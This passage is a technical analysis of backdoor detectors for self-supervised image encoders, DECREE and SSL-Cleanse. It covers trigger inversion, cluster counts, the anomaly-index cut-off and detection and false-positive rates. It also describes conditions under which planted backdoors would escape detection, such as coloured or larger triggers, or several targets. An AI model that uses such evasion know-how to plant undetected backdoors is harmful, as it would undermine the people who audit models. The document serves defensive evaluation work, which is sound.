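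One measure of size does not suit both patch triggers and faint triggers that cover the whole image. On a CIFAR-10 image, a white patch of 10 by 10 pixels has a mask of 1 on 100 pixels, so the mask values add up to 100. A faint white haze with a mask of 0.1 on all 1,024 pixels has a sum of about 102. The patch loss therefore penalizes both triggers almost equally, although the haze is much harder to see.

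The L2 norm separates the patch from the haze. With white stored as 1 in each of the three color channels, ‖m · Δ‖ is √300, or 17.3, for the patch and 0.1 · √3,072, or 5.5, for the haze. Squaring penalizes a few large changes more than many small ones, so the pervasive loss steers the search toward faint patterns that cover the whole image.

The pervasive penalty misses some changes if the search uses it with the stamp above. The product m · Δ is zero wherever the pattern is zero, whatever the mask value. If the program stores black as 0, the search can blacken any part of an image without penalty. Many programs shift pixel values so that 0 is a medium gray, which lets the search replace any part with gray instead.

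This loophole doesn't work for every cluster, because a mostly black image has one particular embedding, which can't be close to all the clusters at once. But a cluster of night scenes might be easy to reach by darkening other images, and the search could then find a pattern with a very small norm even if nobody had tampered with the encoder. Measuring the actual change to the image, m · (Δ − x), would close the loophole.

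### How much a larger trigger costs

Zheng and colleagues start λ at 0.01 and give the schedule for changing it in a supplement. Reproducing the trigger sizes requires that schedule, because the starting value alone gives little information about them.

If |m| in the patch loss is the plain sum of the mask values, a full patch of 10 by 10 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image adds 1.0 to the loss at λ = 0.01. If the stamped images begin with a similarity of 0.2 to the target cluster, the patch can reduce the cosine term by at most 0.8. The loss would therefore be lower with no trigger at all, even if this patch activates a perfect backdoor. For a patch of 24 by 24 pixels on a larger image, the penalty is 5.76 and the cosine term can still fall by only 0.8.

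If |m| is instead the average mask value, replacing the entire image adds only 0.01 to the loss, so the size penalty does little to shrink the trigger.

Depending on how the program scales the mask, the starting value of λ is either too high for a typical patch or too low to have much effect. The later changes in λ therefore have to balance the two terms. They largely determine how small the final trigger is, and they also determine whether the comparison between clusters is fair.

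### Loose and compact clusters

The search compares stamped images with random members of a cluster, and some clusters are more varied than others. This difference alone may change the size of the inverted trigger, although that argument is not in the paper.

Let v₁, …, vₙ be the embeddings of the images in the target cluster, scaled to length 1, and let u be the scaled embedding of a stamped image. If each member is equally likely to serve as the comparison, the expected similarity is

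(1/n) Σⱼ u · vⱼ = u · v̄ = R cos θ

Here, v̄ is the mean of the scaled embeddings, R is its length, and θ is the angle between u and v̄. On average, pulling a stamped image toward random members of a cluster therefore has the same effect as pulling it toward the cluster's mean direction with strength R.

As with DECREE's batches, R is close to 1 for a compact cluster and lower for a loose one. Even a perfect trigger, which gives every stamped image exactly the mean direction, achieves an expected similarity of only R. The expected patch loss is

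−R cos θ + λ|m|

Dividing by R leaves the best trigger unchanged and gives

−cos θ + (λ/R)|m|

A loose cluster behaves as if its λ were higher. At λ = 0.01, the effective weight is 0.011 for a cluster with R = 0.9 and 0.02 for one with R = 0.5. Each additional pixel adds the same penalty in both clusters but a smaller reward in the loose one, so the search stops enlarging the mask sooner there.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that, for both clusters, a mask of s pixels brings cos θ to 1 − exp(−s/20). The best mask is the one at which the gain from another pixel equals its cost:

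s = 20 · ln( R / 20λ )

At λ = 0.01, this comes to 30 pixels for R = 0.9 and 18 pixels for R = 0.5. The loose cluster's mask is 40 percent smaller, although the two clusters are equally easy to reach and neither is the target of a backdoor. Since the verdict depends on whether one trigger is unusually small, a clean encoder with a single very loose cluster could be mistaken for a backdoored one.

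The smaller mask in the example also works less well, reaching a cosine of 0.60 with the cluster's mean direction, compared with 0.78 for the other mask. If we compared only the masks' sizes, we would mistake an unfinished trigger for a very efficient one.

Whether this happens depends on the λ schedule. If λ stays constant, or changes at the same steps and by the same amounts for every cluster, the bias remains. Lowering λ reduces the bias but does not remove it. At λ = 0.001 in the same model, the masks have 76 and 64 pixels, a difference of 15 percent.

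Neural Cleanse adjusts λ separately for each label so that the trigger still works on more than 99 percent of images. An equivalent rule for clusters could require that nearly all stamped images end up closer to the target cluster's center than to any other center. The search would lower λ for a loose cluster until its trigger met the same standard as the other triggers, and the factor R would no longer affect the result. Clusters could still differ in how easy they are to reach, which is what the method is meant to measure.

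A rule based on the average cosine itself would reverse the bias, making compact clusters look suspicious in a clean encoder. Suppose the schedule lowers λ until the expected similarity reaches 0.6. A cluster with R = 0.9 then needs cos θ = 0.67, while one with R = 0.65 needs 0.92. In the model above, this takes 22 pixels for the compact cluster and 51 for the loose one. A cluster with R = 0.5 can never reach 0.6, so its λ would keep falling and its mask could grow to cover the whole image.

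The looseness argument is therefore conclusive when all clusters share the same λ, but not for every λ schedule. The defender can avoid the problem by comparing stamped images with the cluster's mean direction, scaled to length 1, instead of with random members, which removes R from the loss. She can also record the final value of cos θ for each cluster and compare trigger sizes only where these values are similar.

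### What happens when K is wrong

With K = 20 on ImageNet-100, each cluster contains five classes on average, which can hide a backdoor. For example, suppose each class has R = 0.9, and the mean directions of any two classes have a cosine of 0.2, close to the average similarity of clean CIFAR-10 images. Suppose also that the attacker's trigger moves every image exactly to the mean direction of the target class.

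If the target class has its own cluster, the trigger raises the expected similarity between the stamped images and the cluster's members from 0.18 to 0.90. If the cluster contains the target class and four others in equal numbers, the similarity rises only to

0.9 · (1 + 4 · 0.2) / 5 ≈ 0.32

The gain falls from 0.72 to 0.14 because the trigger brings images closer to only a fifth of the cluster. A trigger with a size penalty above 0.14 is no longer worthwhile. Even if λ is low enough to keep the penalty below that, the objective still favors changing the trigger until it resembles all five classes. The resulting trigger may be much larger than the attacker's and no longer stand out from the triggers for other clusters.

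Merging also makes clusters looser. In this example, R falls from 0.9 for a single class to 0.54 for the group of five. In practice, K-means would not merge the classes evenly, so one cluster might contain a single distinctive class and another a dozen similar ones. R would then differ widely between clusters, and with a common λ, trigger sizes would vary more in clean encoders too. A low K can therefore cause both missed backdoors and false positives, which may be why accuracy on ImageNet-100 was poor at K = 20.

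Splitting a class is less harmful. If K-means divides the target class into two clusters, the attacker's trigger brings images close to both, and the search finds two small triggers instead of one. Both still stand out if most other clusters require large triggers. Detection is more likely to fail if the target class makes up much of the shadow dataset, because K-means may divide it into so many clusters that small triggers are no longer outliers.

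Splitting a clean class into two clusters can also make it seem easier to reach. When one half of the class is the target, the search counts images from the other half as non-target images, although they are already close to the target. If all clusters are equally large, these images make up only 1 percent of the non-target images at K = 100 but 11 percent at K = 10.

A high K also causes a problem when the defender has few images. With 1,000 images and K = 100, a cluster contains ten images on average. The search may then find a trigger that imitates a background or color these ten happen to share, instead of one that leads to the class as a whole. The ImageNet-100 comparison tested a K that was too low but not one that was too high, so it doesn't show how serious this problem is.

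The right number of clusters also depends on the backdoor. In Saha and colleagues' Rottweiler experiment, the patched images spread over several dog breeds, so a single cluster for similar breeds might capture that backdoor better than one per breed. For a backdoor with a narrow target, the same cluster would dilute the signal.

### What clusters add to a single global search

Clustering can reveal backdoors that never bring embeddings very close together. Suppose a poisoning attack moves images into the target class but leaves them as varied as the class's ordinary members, with R = 0.9. Their average similarity is then R², or 0.81, well below the 0.99 that DECREE requires. SSL-Cleanse instead compares the images with members of the target class, and 0.81 is close to 0.90, the maximum average similarity to those members.

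SSL-Cleanse also tolerates images that don't respond to the trigger. A single unresponsive image in a batch of 128 can violate DECREE's constraint, but a trigger that works on 80 percent of images still achieves about 80 percent of the possible improvement in SSL-Cleanse's losses. This suits attacks such as CTRL, which don't succeed on every image. The schedule for λ could undo this advantage, though, if the mask can shrink only once the trigger works on nearly every image.

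A suspicious cluster also gives the defender a clue to the attacker's target, because she can look at its images and see that they mostly show, for example, one kind of dog. DECREE provides no comparable clue. SSL-Cleanse also uses the inverted trigger to repair the encoder, by retraining it to ignore the trigger.

However, the defender has to run many more searches. With two losses and 100 clusters, SSL-Cleanse inverts 200 triggers for one encoder, while DECREE inverts one. Each additional search makes it more likely that a clean encoder will produce an unusually small trigger.

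The named target also has to be among the unlabeled images. Feng and colleagues' BadEncoder test with a house-number target would be a difficult case, because CIFAR-10 images show animals and vehicles, not digits. The attacker's trigger might move every image to the same place, but one that isn't close to any cluster.

If that place lies in the middle of the clean clusters, as Feng and colleagues' plots suggest, the trigger may bring images closer to all of them by similar amounts. The search would then find triggers of similar size for every cluster, so none would stand out. DECREE would need only one of these small triggers to detect the backdoor, provided it brings the embeddings close enough together.

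## Turning an inverted trigger into a verdict

After inverting a trigger, the defender has to decide whether it is small enough to suggest a backdoor. DECREE compares the trigger's size with a fixed cut-off, while SSL-Cleanse compares the triggers for different clusters, so the two can reach different verdicts on a clean encoder that is easy to manipulate in general. Suppose such an encoder needs only half the usual change to an image to move its embedding anywhere. DECREE's trigger might then shrink from 15 percent of the largest possible norm to 7.5 percent, and DECREE would wrongly report a backdoor. In SSL-Cleanse, the triggers for all the clusters would shrink by half, so none would stand out.

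### DECREE's fixed cut-off

The PL1-norm is the L1 norm of the inverted trigger divided by the largest L1 norm an input can have. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an all-white image has the largest norm, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each).

Feng and colleagues call DECREE's output an estimated probability that the encoder has a backdoor, but it can only be 1 (if the PL1-norm is below the cut-off, τ = 0.1) or 0. An encoder with a PL1-norm of 0.099 gets the same verdict as one with 0.01, so a defender should look at the norm as well as the verdict.

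In one of their tests, the inverted triggers for five encoders backdoored with a 10-by-10-pixel white square had an average L1 norm of 113.99. The PL1-norm is 113.99 / 3,072, or 0.037. A fully replaced pixel adds 3 to the L1 norm, one for each color channel, so the average inverted trigger is equivalent to about 38 fully replaced pixels, compared with 100 in the planted square.

This conversion assumes that the norm counts each mask value three times, as in the planted square's norm of 300. If it counted each value once, replacing the whole image would give a PL1-norm of one third, and a cut-off of 0.1 would correspond to 30 percent of the image.

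With the threefold count, the cut-off for a CIFAR-10 image is an L1 norm of 307, or about 102 pixels, which is barely more than the area of the planted square. For a 224-by-224 image, the cut-off is a norm of 15,053, or about 5,018 pixels, roughly the area of a 71-by-71 square.

### The tests behind 0.1

Feng and colleagues varied the planted trigger to test whether the PL1-norm stayed below 0.1. Each value in the table is an average over five encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with a house-number image as the target.

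| Planted trigger | Position | Share of image | Average PL1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 5 × 5 | Lower right | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| White, 7 × 7 | Lower right | 4.8% | 0.014 |
| White, 10 × 10 | Lower right | 9.8% | 0.037 |
| White, 12 × 12 | Lower right | 14.1% | 0.044 |
| White, 14 × 14 | Lower right | 19.1% | 0.049 |
| White, 10 × 10 | Center | 9.8% | 0.044 |
| White, 10 × 10 | Upper left | 9.8% | 0.040 |
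| Random texture, 10 × 10 | Lower right | 9.8% | 0.016 |
| Green, 10 × 10 | Lower right | 9.8% | 0.082 |
| Purple, 10 × 10 | Lower right | 9.8% | 0.081 |

All the averages are below the cut-off, and neither the position of the square nor the number of shadow images makes much difference. The average for the standard white square was 0.037 with 1,000 shadow images and 0.034 with 50.

The two largest white squares cover more than 10 percent of the image, so they would fail the test for a small trigger. DECREE detects these backdoors only because its search finds a smaller pattern that also activates them.

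Color has a much larger effect. The values for the green and purple squares are close to the cut-off, and with an average of 0.082, some of the five encoders could still be above it. For example, four encoders at 0.075 and one at 0.11 would give the same average, and DECREE would miss the fifth.

Feng and colleagues also varied size and color separately. Enlarging the white square from 10 to 14 pixels per side raised the average norm of the inverted trigger by 32 percent. The same increase for a green square would raise its PL1-norm from 0.082 to about 0.108, above the cut-off, and DECREE would miss a backdoor whose trigger covers less than a fifth of the image. This is an extrapolation, since the effects of color and size may not combine so simply, but the cut-off should work for triggers of this size.

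They set the cut-off at a PL1-norm of 0.1, which they consider a reasonable upper limit for triggers inverted from backdoored encoders. Even patches that cover almost a fifth of the image produce PL1-norms below 0.1, because the encoder learns only part of the trigger. In their view, larger patches would be too conspicuous for an attacker to use.

The argument concerns only backdoored encoders, but a cut-off must also lie below the triggers inverted from clean encoders, and a limit on the attacker's patch can't establish that. The assumption that large triggers are conspicuous also fails for pervasive triggers, since a faint pattern can cover the whole image without attracting attention.

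### One cut-off for different encoders

Feng and colleagues used the same cut-off for all 444 encoders in their 2023 evaluation. They also measured how well the PL1-norm separates clean from backdoored encoders across all cut-offs, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored encoder has a smaller PL1-norm than a randomly chosen clean one. It was 0.998 for all encoders together. For the individual pre-training datasets, it was 0.999 for CIFAR-10 and 1.000 for both ImageNet and CLIP.

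These figures are strong evidence that the PL1-norm ranks the tested encoders well, but they do not support 0.1 in particular, because the AUC takes every possible cut-off into account. An AUC of 1.000 means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, but a defender has to choose one without knowing which encoders have backdoors. Feng and colleagues note that a slightly higher cut-off would have worked better for CLIP encoders with a caption as the target, which they could see because they knew which encoders had backdoors.

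Dividing by the largest possible norm puts small and large images on one scale, but 10 percent doesn't necessarily mean the same thing for both. In Feng and colleagues' examples, the inverted triggers had norms of 4 to 6 percent of the maximum at both resolutions, but only because, on the larger images, the search returned triggers larger than the small planted square.

On large images, the cut-off therefore allows for an imperfect search as well as the size of the attacker's patch. A better optimizer could find smaller triggers for both backdoored and clean encoders, so some clean encoders might fall below 0.1.

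The network's architecture may matter too. In the same examples, the trigger from the clean CIFAR-10 ResNet50 was about 1.6 times as large as the one from the clean ResNet34, but there was only one encoder of each, so the difference could be due to chance. The evaluation used only ResNets, so it doesn't show whether 0.1 suits a vision transformer, a widely used design that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles.

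A defender could choose a cut-off for a new architecture by running DECREE on several clean encoders of the same design, but such encoders may be hard to find. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), a paper on finding backdoors in classifiers, rules out clean reference models because a defender who had one could simply use it for the task. This objection is weaker for calibration, because an older or less accurate encoder that the defender trusts but would not want to build on might still show what trigger size to expect.

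### The outlier test in SSL-Cleanse

SSL-Cleanse avoids the need for a reference encoder by comparing clusters within the suspect encoder. Zheng and colleagues call this step the Size-Norm Trigger Outlier Detector. It uses one list for the mask sizes of the patch triggers and another for the norms of the pervasive triggers, with one entry per cluster in each. For an entry sᵢ, the Anomaly Index is

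AIᵢ = |sᵢ − median(s)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of how far the entries are from their median. A single extreme entry barely changes the MAD but can greatly increase the standard deviation.

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives the standard deviation. Zheng and colleagues count a value as an outlier if its index is above 2, and they call the encoder backdoored if either list contains an outlier.

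The printed formula does not match their description of the test. They write that a suspicious trigger should be substantially smaller than the others, but the absolute value in the formula gives an unusually large trigger a high index too. A large trigger means that a cluster is hard to reach, which is not a sign of a backdoor. A program therefore has to check that sᵢ is below the median before it counts the outlier. In *Neural Cleanse*, where the index comes from, Wang, Yao and colleagues consider only outliers at the small end.

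### A worked example

Suppose that an encoder has ten clusters, and that the patch search returns masks of 90, 95, 97, 100, 100, 105, 108, 110, 115 and 40 pixels. The median is 100. In increasing order, the distances from the median are

0, 0, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10, 15, 60

The MAD is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, at 6.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives an estimated standard deviation of 9.64. The smallest mask has an index of 60 / 9.64, or 6.2, so the test reports a backdoor.

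If the mask size of 40 were 79 instead, the median and MAD would stay the same, and the index would fall to 21 / 9.64, or 2.2. The test would still report a backdoor, although this mask is only 21 percent smaller than the median. A clean encoder could produce a gap of that size because some of its clusters are more compact than others.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, an unusually large mask can also get a high index. If the largest mask in the same example had 125 pixels instead of 115, its index would be 2.6. A program that followed the printed formula without checking whether the mask was unusually small or large would treat the cluster that is hardest to reach as the target of a backdoor.

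The index measures distance relative to the spread, so the same trigger may look suspicious in one encoder and ordinary in another. It also has an upper limit for small triggers. No mask can be smaller than zero, so the largest index a small mask can have is

median / (1.4826 · MAD)

Even a mask of zero pixels has an anomaly index below 2 whenever the MAD exceeds 34 percent of the median mask size. With a median of 100 pixels and a MAD of 35, for example, its index is only 1.93. If mask sizes vary this much between clusters, the test cannot detect any backdoor, however small its trigger.

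Xiang and colleagues use the reciprocals of the trigger sizes instead, which removes the upper limit because 1/s grows without bound as s approaches zero. In the ten-cluster example, this would raise the index of the 40-pixel mask from 6.2 to 16 and that of the 79-pixel mask from 2.2 to 2.8. The change therefore helps reveal very small triggers but does not prevent false alarms over moderately small ones.

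### Why many clusters produce false alarms

Wang and colleagues claimed in 2019 that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95 percent chance of being an outlier. Under a normal distribution, an ordinary value lies more than two standard deviations from the center about 4.6 percent of the time, or 2.3 percent on the small side alone. These figures are the chance that an ordinary value looks unusual, not the chance that an unusual-looking value is an outlier. The chance that such a value comes from a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

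*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) extends the claim from single values to whole models, stating that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95 percent likely to have a backdoor. Wang and colleagues similarly inferred that a model with an index above 3 is more than 99.7 percent likely to be infected. But a model's index is that of its smallest trigger, and the smallest of many values is likely to look unusual.

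Suppose that the trigger sizes in a clean encoder are independent and follow a normal distribution whose median and spread the defender knows exactly. Each size then has a 2.275 percent chance of falling low enough to raise an alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm among K clusters is

1 − (1 − 0.02275)^K

This probability is 21 percent for 10 clusters and 90 percent for 100. SSL-Cleanse has two lists, and if they were independent, the probabilities would rise to 37 and 99 percent. The true increase should be smaller, because a cluster that is easy to reach with a patch may also be easy to reach with a pervasive trigger.

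The problem is worse when backdoors are rare. Suppose one encoder in 100 has a backdoor, and the test detects every backdoor but also flags 21 percent of clean encoders. Fewer than 5 percent of the encoders it flags would then have a backdoor.

Real trigger sizes may behave quite differently from this model. Wang and colleagues scanned a face-recognition classifier with 1,283 labels, one of them backdoored, and wrongly tagged 23 of the others. The model fits this result well, since chance alone would produce about 29 such errors. But when they scanned a clean version of the classifier, no label had an index above 2, which would be almost impossible with so many independent, normally distributed sizes.

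A skewed distribution could explain the clean result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trigger norms are asymmetric, since they cannot be negative but can be very large. If most of the spread comes from large triggers, few small ones will be far enough below the median to be flagged. The upper limit on the index also makes such flags rarer.

The calculated false-alarm rate of 90 percent for 100 clusters is also too high to fit SSL-Cleanse's own results. With K = 100, the method was 80 percent accurate on ImageNet-100, so if half of the encoders were clean, it raised false alarms on at most 40 percent of the clean ones. The calculation shows why a cut-off of 2 does not rule out false alarms, but measuring how often they occur requires tests on clean encoders.

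### Raising the cut-off with the number of clusters

Xiang and colleagues adjust the cut-off to the number of comparisons. For N independent, normally distributed values, the probability that all of them stay below θ standard deviations is Φ(θ)^N, where Φ(θ) is the probability for one value. To keep the chance of any false alarm at β, the defender sets this equal to 1 − β and solves for θ:

θ = Φ⁻¹( (1 − β)^(1/N) )

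With β = 0.05, the cut-off is 2.57 for 10 comparisons and 3.28 for 100. A defender who treats SSL-Cleanse's two lists as separate comparisons would use 2.80 for 10 clusters and 3.47 for 100.

In the worked example, a cut-off of 2.57 clears the encoder whose smallest mask has 79 pixels and still flags the one whose smallest mask has 40. However, raising the cut-off makes weaker backdoors harder to detect. With the same median and spread, a mask has to be below 81 pixels to be flagged at a cut-off of 2, below 75 at 2.57 and below 68 at 3.28.

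The adjusted cut-off still assumes a normal distribution, and that assumption can fail badly. When Xiang and colleagues set Neural Cleanse to a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it flagged 40 percent of clean CIFAR-10 classifiers. It flagged only 10 percent of clean traffic-sign classifiers, which have 43 labels instead of 10, so the number of comparisons can't be the main reason for the excess on CIFAR-10.

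They also inverted a separate trigger for every pair of source and target classes, which gives 90 triggers per CIFAR-10 classifier. A plain MAD test on these triggers flagged all ten clean classifiers, and changing the confidence level did not solve the problem. Xiang and colleagues attribute these false positives to natural backdoors, which are small changes that nobody planted but that still switch the predicted class from one to another. Cats and dogs, for example, may share enough features for a small patch to switch the prediction between them. Such a trigger is unusually small, so no correction for chance can remove it without also hiding planted triggers of the same size.

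Clusters of unlabeled images could have natural backdoors too. SSL-Cleanse searches for a trigger that works on images from all the other clusters, so natural backdoors should be rarer than when comparing single pairs of clusters. They could still occur if one class is split between two clusters.

### Few clusters and several targets

Using fewer clusters reduces the number of comparisons but makes the median and the MAD less reliable. With only three clusters, masks of 97, 100 and 101 pixels give the smallest an index of 2.02, so a three-pixel difference is enough for the test to report a backdoor. Masks of 40, 100 and 130 pixels give the smallest an index of only 1.35, so the test misses a trigger whose mask is less than half the size of the others. The problem is milder with ten clusters, but the MAD still tends to underestimate the spread in small samples, so the false-alarm rate is probably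 higher than the 21 percent calculated above.

The relative test also works only if most clusters are free of backdoors. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption about labels, arguing that an attacker who planted many backdoors in one model would risk discovery. In the ten-cluster example, a single mask of 40 pixels has an index of 6.2. If the masks of 90, 95 and 97 pixels also shrink to 40, all four small masks have an index of 3.2, still high enough to detect them. If one of the masks of 100 pixels shrinks to 40 as well, half of the masks are small, the median falls to 70 and the MAD rises to 30. All five small masks then have an index of 0.67, and the test detects none of them.

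A single backdoor can have the same effect if K-means splits its target class across half the clusters. DECREE does not have this weakness because its cut-off does not depend on other triggers.

Xiang and colleagues reduce the problem for classifiers by separating the suspicious triggers from the rest before they estimate the spread. They test whether the trigger for one pair of classes also works for other pairs. An attacker's trigger should carry over between the targeted pairs, whereas a natural backdoor between cats and dogs should not make the classifier label trucks as ships. They group the pairs whose triggers carry over, calculate the median and MAD from the remaining pairs only, and compare the group's median with those values. On CIFAR-10, this method flagged one of ten clean classifiers and detected an average of 91 percent of the backdoored ones, including classifiers in which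 every class was a target.

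## Detection rates and false positives on clean encoders

Feng et al. (2023) tested DECREE on 444 encoders, and it wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of the clean ones. Zheng et al. (ECCV 2024) tested SSL-Cleanse on 1,200 encoders, and it wrongly flagged 12.3 percent of the clean ones. The two tests used different attacks and clean encoders, so they do not show which method would do better on the same encoder.

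### DECREE on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. For each combination of training data, network and attack, they made three groups of backdoored encoders, one per target: a "priority" traffic sign from GTSRB, a digit "one" from SVHN and a truck from STL-10. The attacker's target was an image in most of the tests and a set of captions in the rest.

| Training data and network | Type of target | Clean encoders flagged | Caught, traffic sign | Caught, digit | Caught, truck |
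|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Image | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | Image | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Image | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Image | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| CLIP, ResNet50 | Image | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| CLIP, ResNet50 | Captions | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
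| Total | | 2 of 111 | 111 of 111 | 108 of 111 | 111 of 111 |

DECREE caught 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders, or 99.1 percent. Both false positives were ResNet18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

The original results table has a block for each of the three targets and repeats the same clean encoders in every block, so the two false positives appear three times. Adding up the blocks would give 6 false positives among 333 clean encoders, which is the same rate but three times the actual sample size. The repetition also affects the paper's statement that DECREE was 100 percent accurate in 14 of 18 scenarios, because the same two false positives account for three of the four exceptions.

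Neither paper gives confidence intervals. The 95 percent Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, is 0.5 to 6.3 percent for DECREE's false-positive rate and 97.4 to 99.7 percent for its detection rate. Using 6 of 333 for the false positives would misleadingly lower the upper end of that interval to 3.9 percent.

These intervals assume that the encoders are independent, which is doubtful for CLIP. Feng and colleagues downloaded a pretrained CLIP encoder and fine-tuned it on ImageNet, so their clean CLIP encoders probably share a starting point. The two CLIP rows may also contain the same 12 clean encoders. In the paper's examples, the trigger inverted from the clean CLIP encoder has the same norm, 25,205.1, for both types of attack. If all 12 are the same, the test had 99 distinct clean encoders instead of 111.

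The results for single rows are much less certain than the total. Two false positives among 30 encoders is a rate of 6.7 percent, with an interval of 1.8 to 21.3 percent. Finding no false positives among 12 ImageNet encoders is compatible with a true rate as high as 24 percent. The two false positives are also weak evidence that ResNet18 is especially prone to false alarms, because two placed at random among the 111 clean encoders would land in the same row 19 percent of the time.

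DECREE did worst on CLIP encoders whose target was captions about the digit "one". It missed 3 of the 12 backdoored encoders and flagged no clean ones, so its accuracy was 87.5 percent but its detection rate was only 75 percent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to using 18 captions for each target, such as "a blurry photo of a truck", which may make the embeddings of triggered images less concentrated. But the other two caption targets used the same 18 templates, and DECREE caught all 24 of those encoders. The difference could be chance, since three misses placed at random among 36 encoders would all fall in the same group of 12 about 9 percent of the time.

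The AUC of 0.998 means that the clean encoder had the smaller trigger in about 74 of the 36,963 possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean encoder.

### Which backdoors counted

Feng and colleagues tested only some of the backdoored encoders they made. When the target was an image, they kept an encoder only if the attack success rate on the downstream task was at least 99 percent and the classifier's accuracy on clean images was above 70 percent.

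That rule makes sense for a method designed to find backdoors that work on practically every image. DECREE detected all 297 encoders with image targets, which puts its true detection rate for such backdoors above 98 percent. Because of the rule, this figure does not apply to weaker backdoors, even those made with the same attack.

Encoders with caption targets needed a backdoor z-score above 2.5 to qualify. This is about half the value that Carlini and Terzis reported for their own attack, so the group could include weaker backdoors. All three of DECREE's misses were in this group, where it detected 33 of 36 encoders (91.7 percent, with an interval of 78 to 97 percent).

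### How the clean encoders were trained

DECREE's false-positive rate could depend on the training method, since some methods may give ordinary images more similar embeddings than others do. BYOL may be one such method because it trains without negative pairs.

Feng and colleagues name a training method only for the CLIP encoders, which they fine-tuned with SimCLR. They name none for the 87 clean encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which include both false positives. SimCLR is a reasonable guess for these, because Feng and colleagues built the image-target attacks with BadEncoder's released code, and Jia and colleagues use SimCLR to explain BadEncoder. Feng and colleagues' paper mentions MoCo only as background and never mentions BYOL.

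The 2023 test provides no identifiable result for a clean MoCo or BYOL encoder, so a defender who scans one with DECREE cannot assume the overall false-positive rate of 1.8 percent applies to it.

### SSL-Cleanse on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues compared encoders trained with BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2 on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100, using SSL-Backdoor and CTRL as the attacks. Each of the 12 combinations of attack, training method and dataset had 50 clean and 50 backdoored ResNet18 encoders.

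SSL-Cleanse correctly classified 976 of the 1,200 encoders, or 81.33 percent. It detected 450 of the 600 backdoored encoders (75 percent, interval 71 to 78 percent) and wrongly flagged 74 of the 600 clean ones (12.3 percent, interval 9.9 to 15.2 percent).

The SSL-Cleanse abstract reports an "average detection success rate of 82.2%" on ImageNet-100, which is the accuracy on clean and backdoored encoders together. SSL-Cleanse detected 79.7% of the backdoored ImageNet-100 encoders.

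The following table gives the number of backdoored encoders detected out of 50, with the attack success rate in parentheses. Zheng and colleagues measured the success rates in a separate backdoor-removal test, before removing the backdoors.

| Training data | Attack | BYOL | SimCLR | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSL-Backdoor | 35 (48%) | 33 (42%) | 31 (38%) |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 36 (60%) | 39 (82%) | 37 (78%) |
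| ImageNet-100 | SSL-Backdoor | 38 (33%) | 34 (32%) | 36 (35%) |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 43 (45%) | 46 (45%) | 42 (36%) |

None of these backdoors would have met the 99 percent requirement in the DECREE test. SSL-Cleanse was therefore tested on harder backdoors, which must explain part of the gap between the 75 and 99 percent detection rates.

SSL-Cleanse tended to catch more encoders when the backdoors were stronger. On CIFAR-10, the six groups of encoders rank in the same order by attack success rate as by number caught, which ranges from 31 to 39. The two rankings nearly match on ImageNet-100. Attack success rate can't be the only factor, though, because SSL-Cleanse caught more encoders on ImageNet-100, where the attacks were mostly weaker.

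The method detected 81 percent of the CTRL encoders and 69 percent of the SSL-Backdoor ones. The attacker's choice of target class mattered less. Zheng and colleagues tried each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and accuracy was above 75 percent for all of them.

### False positives by training method and dataset

The next table gives the number of clean encoders, out of 50 for each combination, that SSL-Cleanse wrongly flagged. Because these encoders had no backdoor, the attack column only shows which backdoored encoders were in the same test.

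| Training data | Attack in the same test | BYOL | SimCLR | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSL-Backdoor | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| ImageNet-100 | SSL-Backdoor | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 25 of 200 (12.5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 25 of 200 (12.5%) |

The training method made almost no difference to the false positive rate. With 200 clean encoders per method, the difference between two methods is uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a moderate effect but probably not a large one.

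This result does not carry over to DECREE, which uses a fixed cut-off. A training method that makes encoders easier to manipulate in general could change DECREE's results without affecting SSL-Cleanse's comparison between clusters.

The false positive rate seems to depend more on the dataset. SSL-Cleanse flagged 28 of 300 clean CIFAR-10 encoders (9.3 percent) and 46 of 300 clean ImageNet-100 encoders (15.3 percent). If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 2.5 percent of the time. The higher rate on ImageNet-100 is unsurprising because SSL-Cleanse compares more clusters there.

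Zheng and colleagues give two different results for the CIFAR-10 group with BYOL encoders and the CTRL attack. Their main table lists 36 backdoored encoders detected and 4 false positives. A second table, which varies the number of unlabeled images, lists 38 detected and 8 false positives for the largest sample, 10 percent of the training data. The two tables agree for the corresponding ImageNet-100 group (43 detected and 8 false positives), which suggests that the main results also used 10 percent. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

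This group's false-positive rate is either 8 or 16 percent, depending on the table. Replacing the 4 with an 8 would raise the overall CIFAR-10 rate to 10.7 percent. The gap between the datasets would then be 4.7 percentage points, which chance could plausibly explain.

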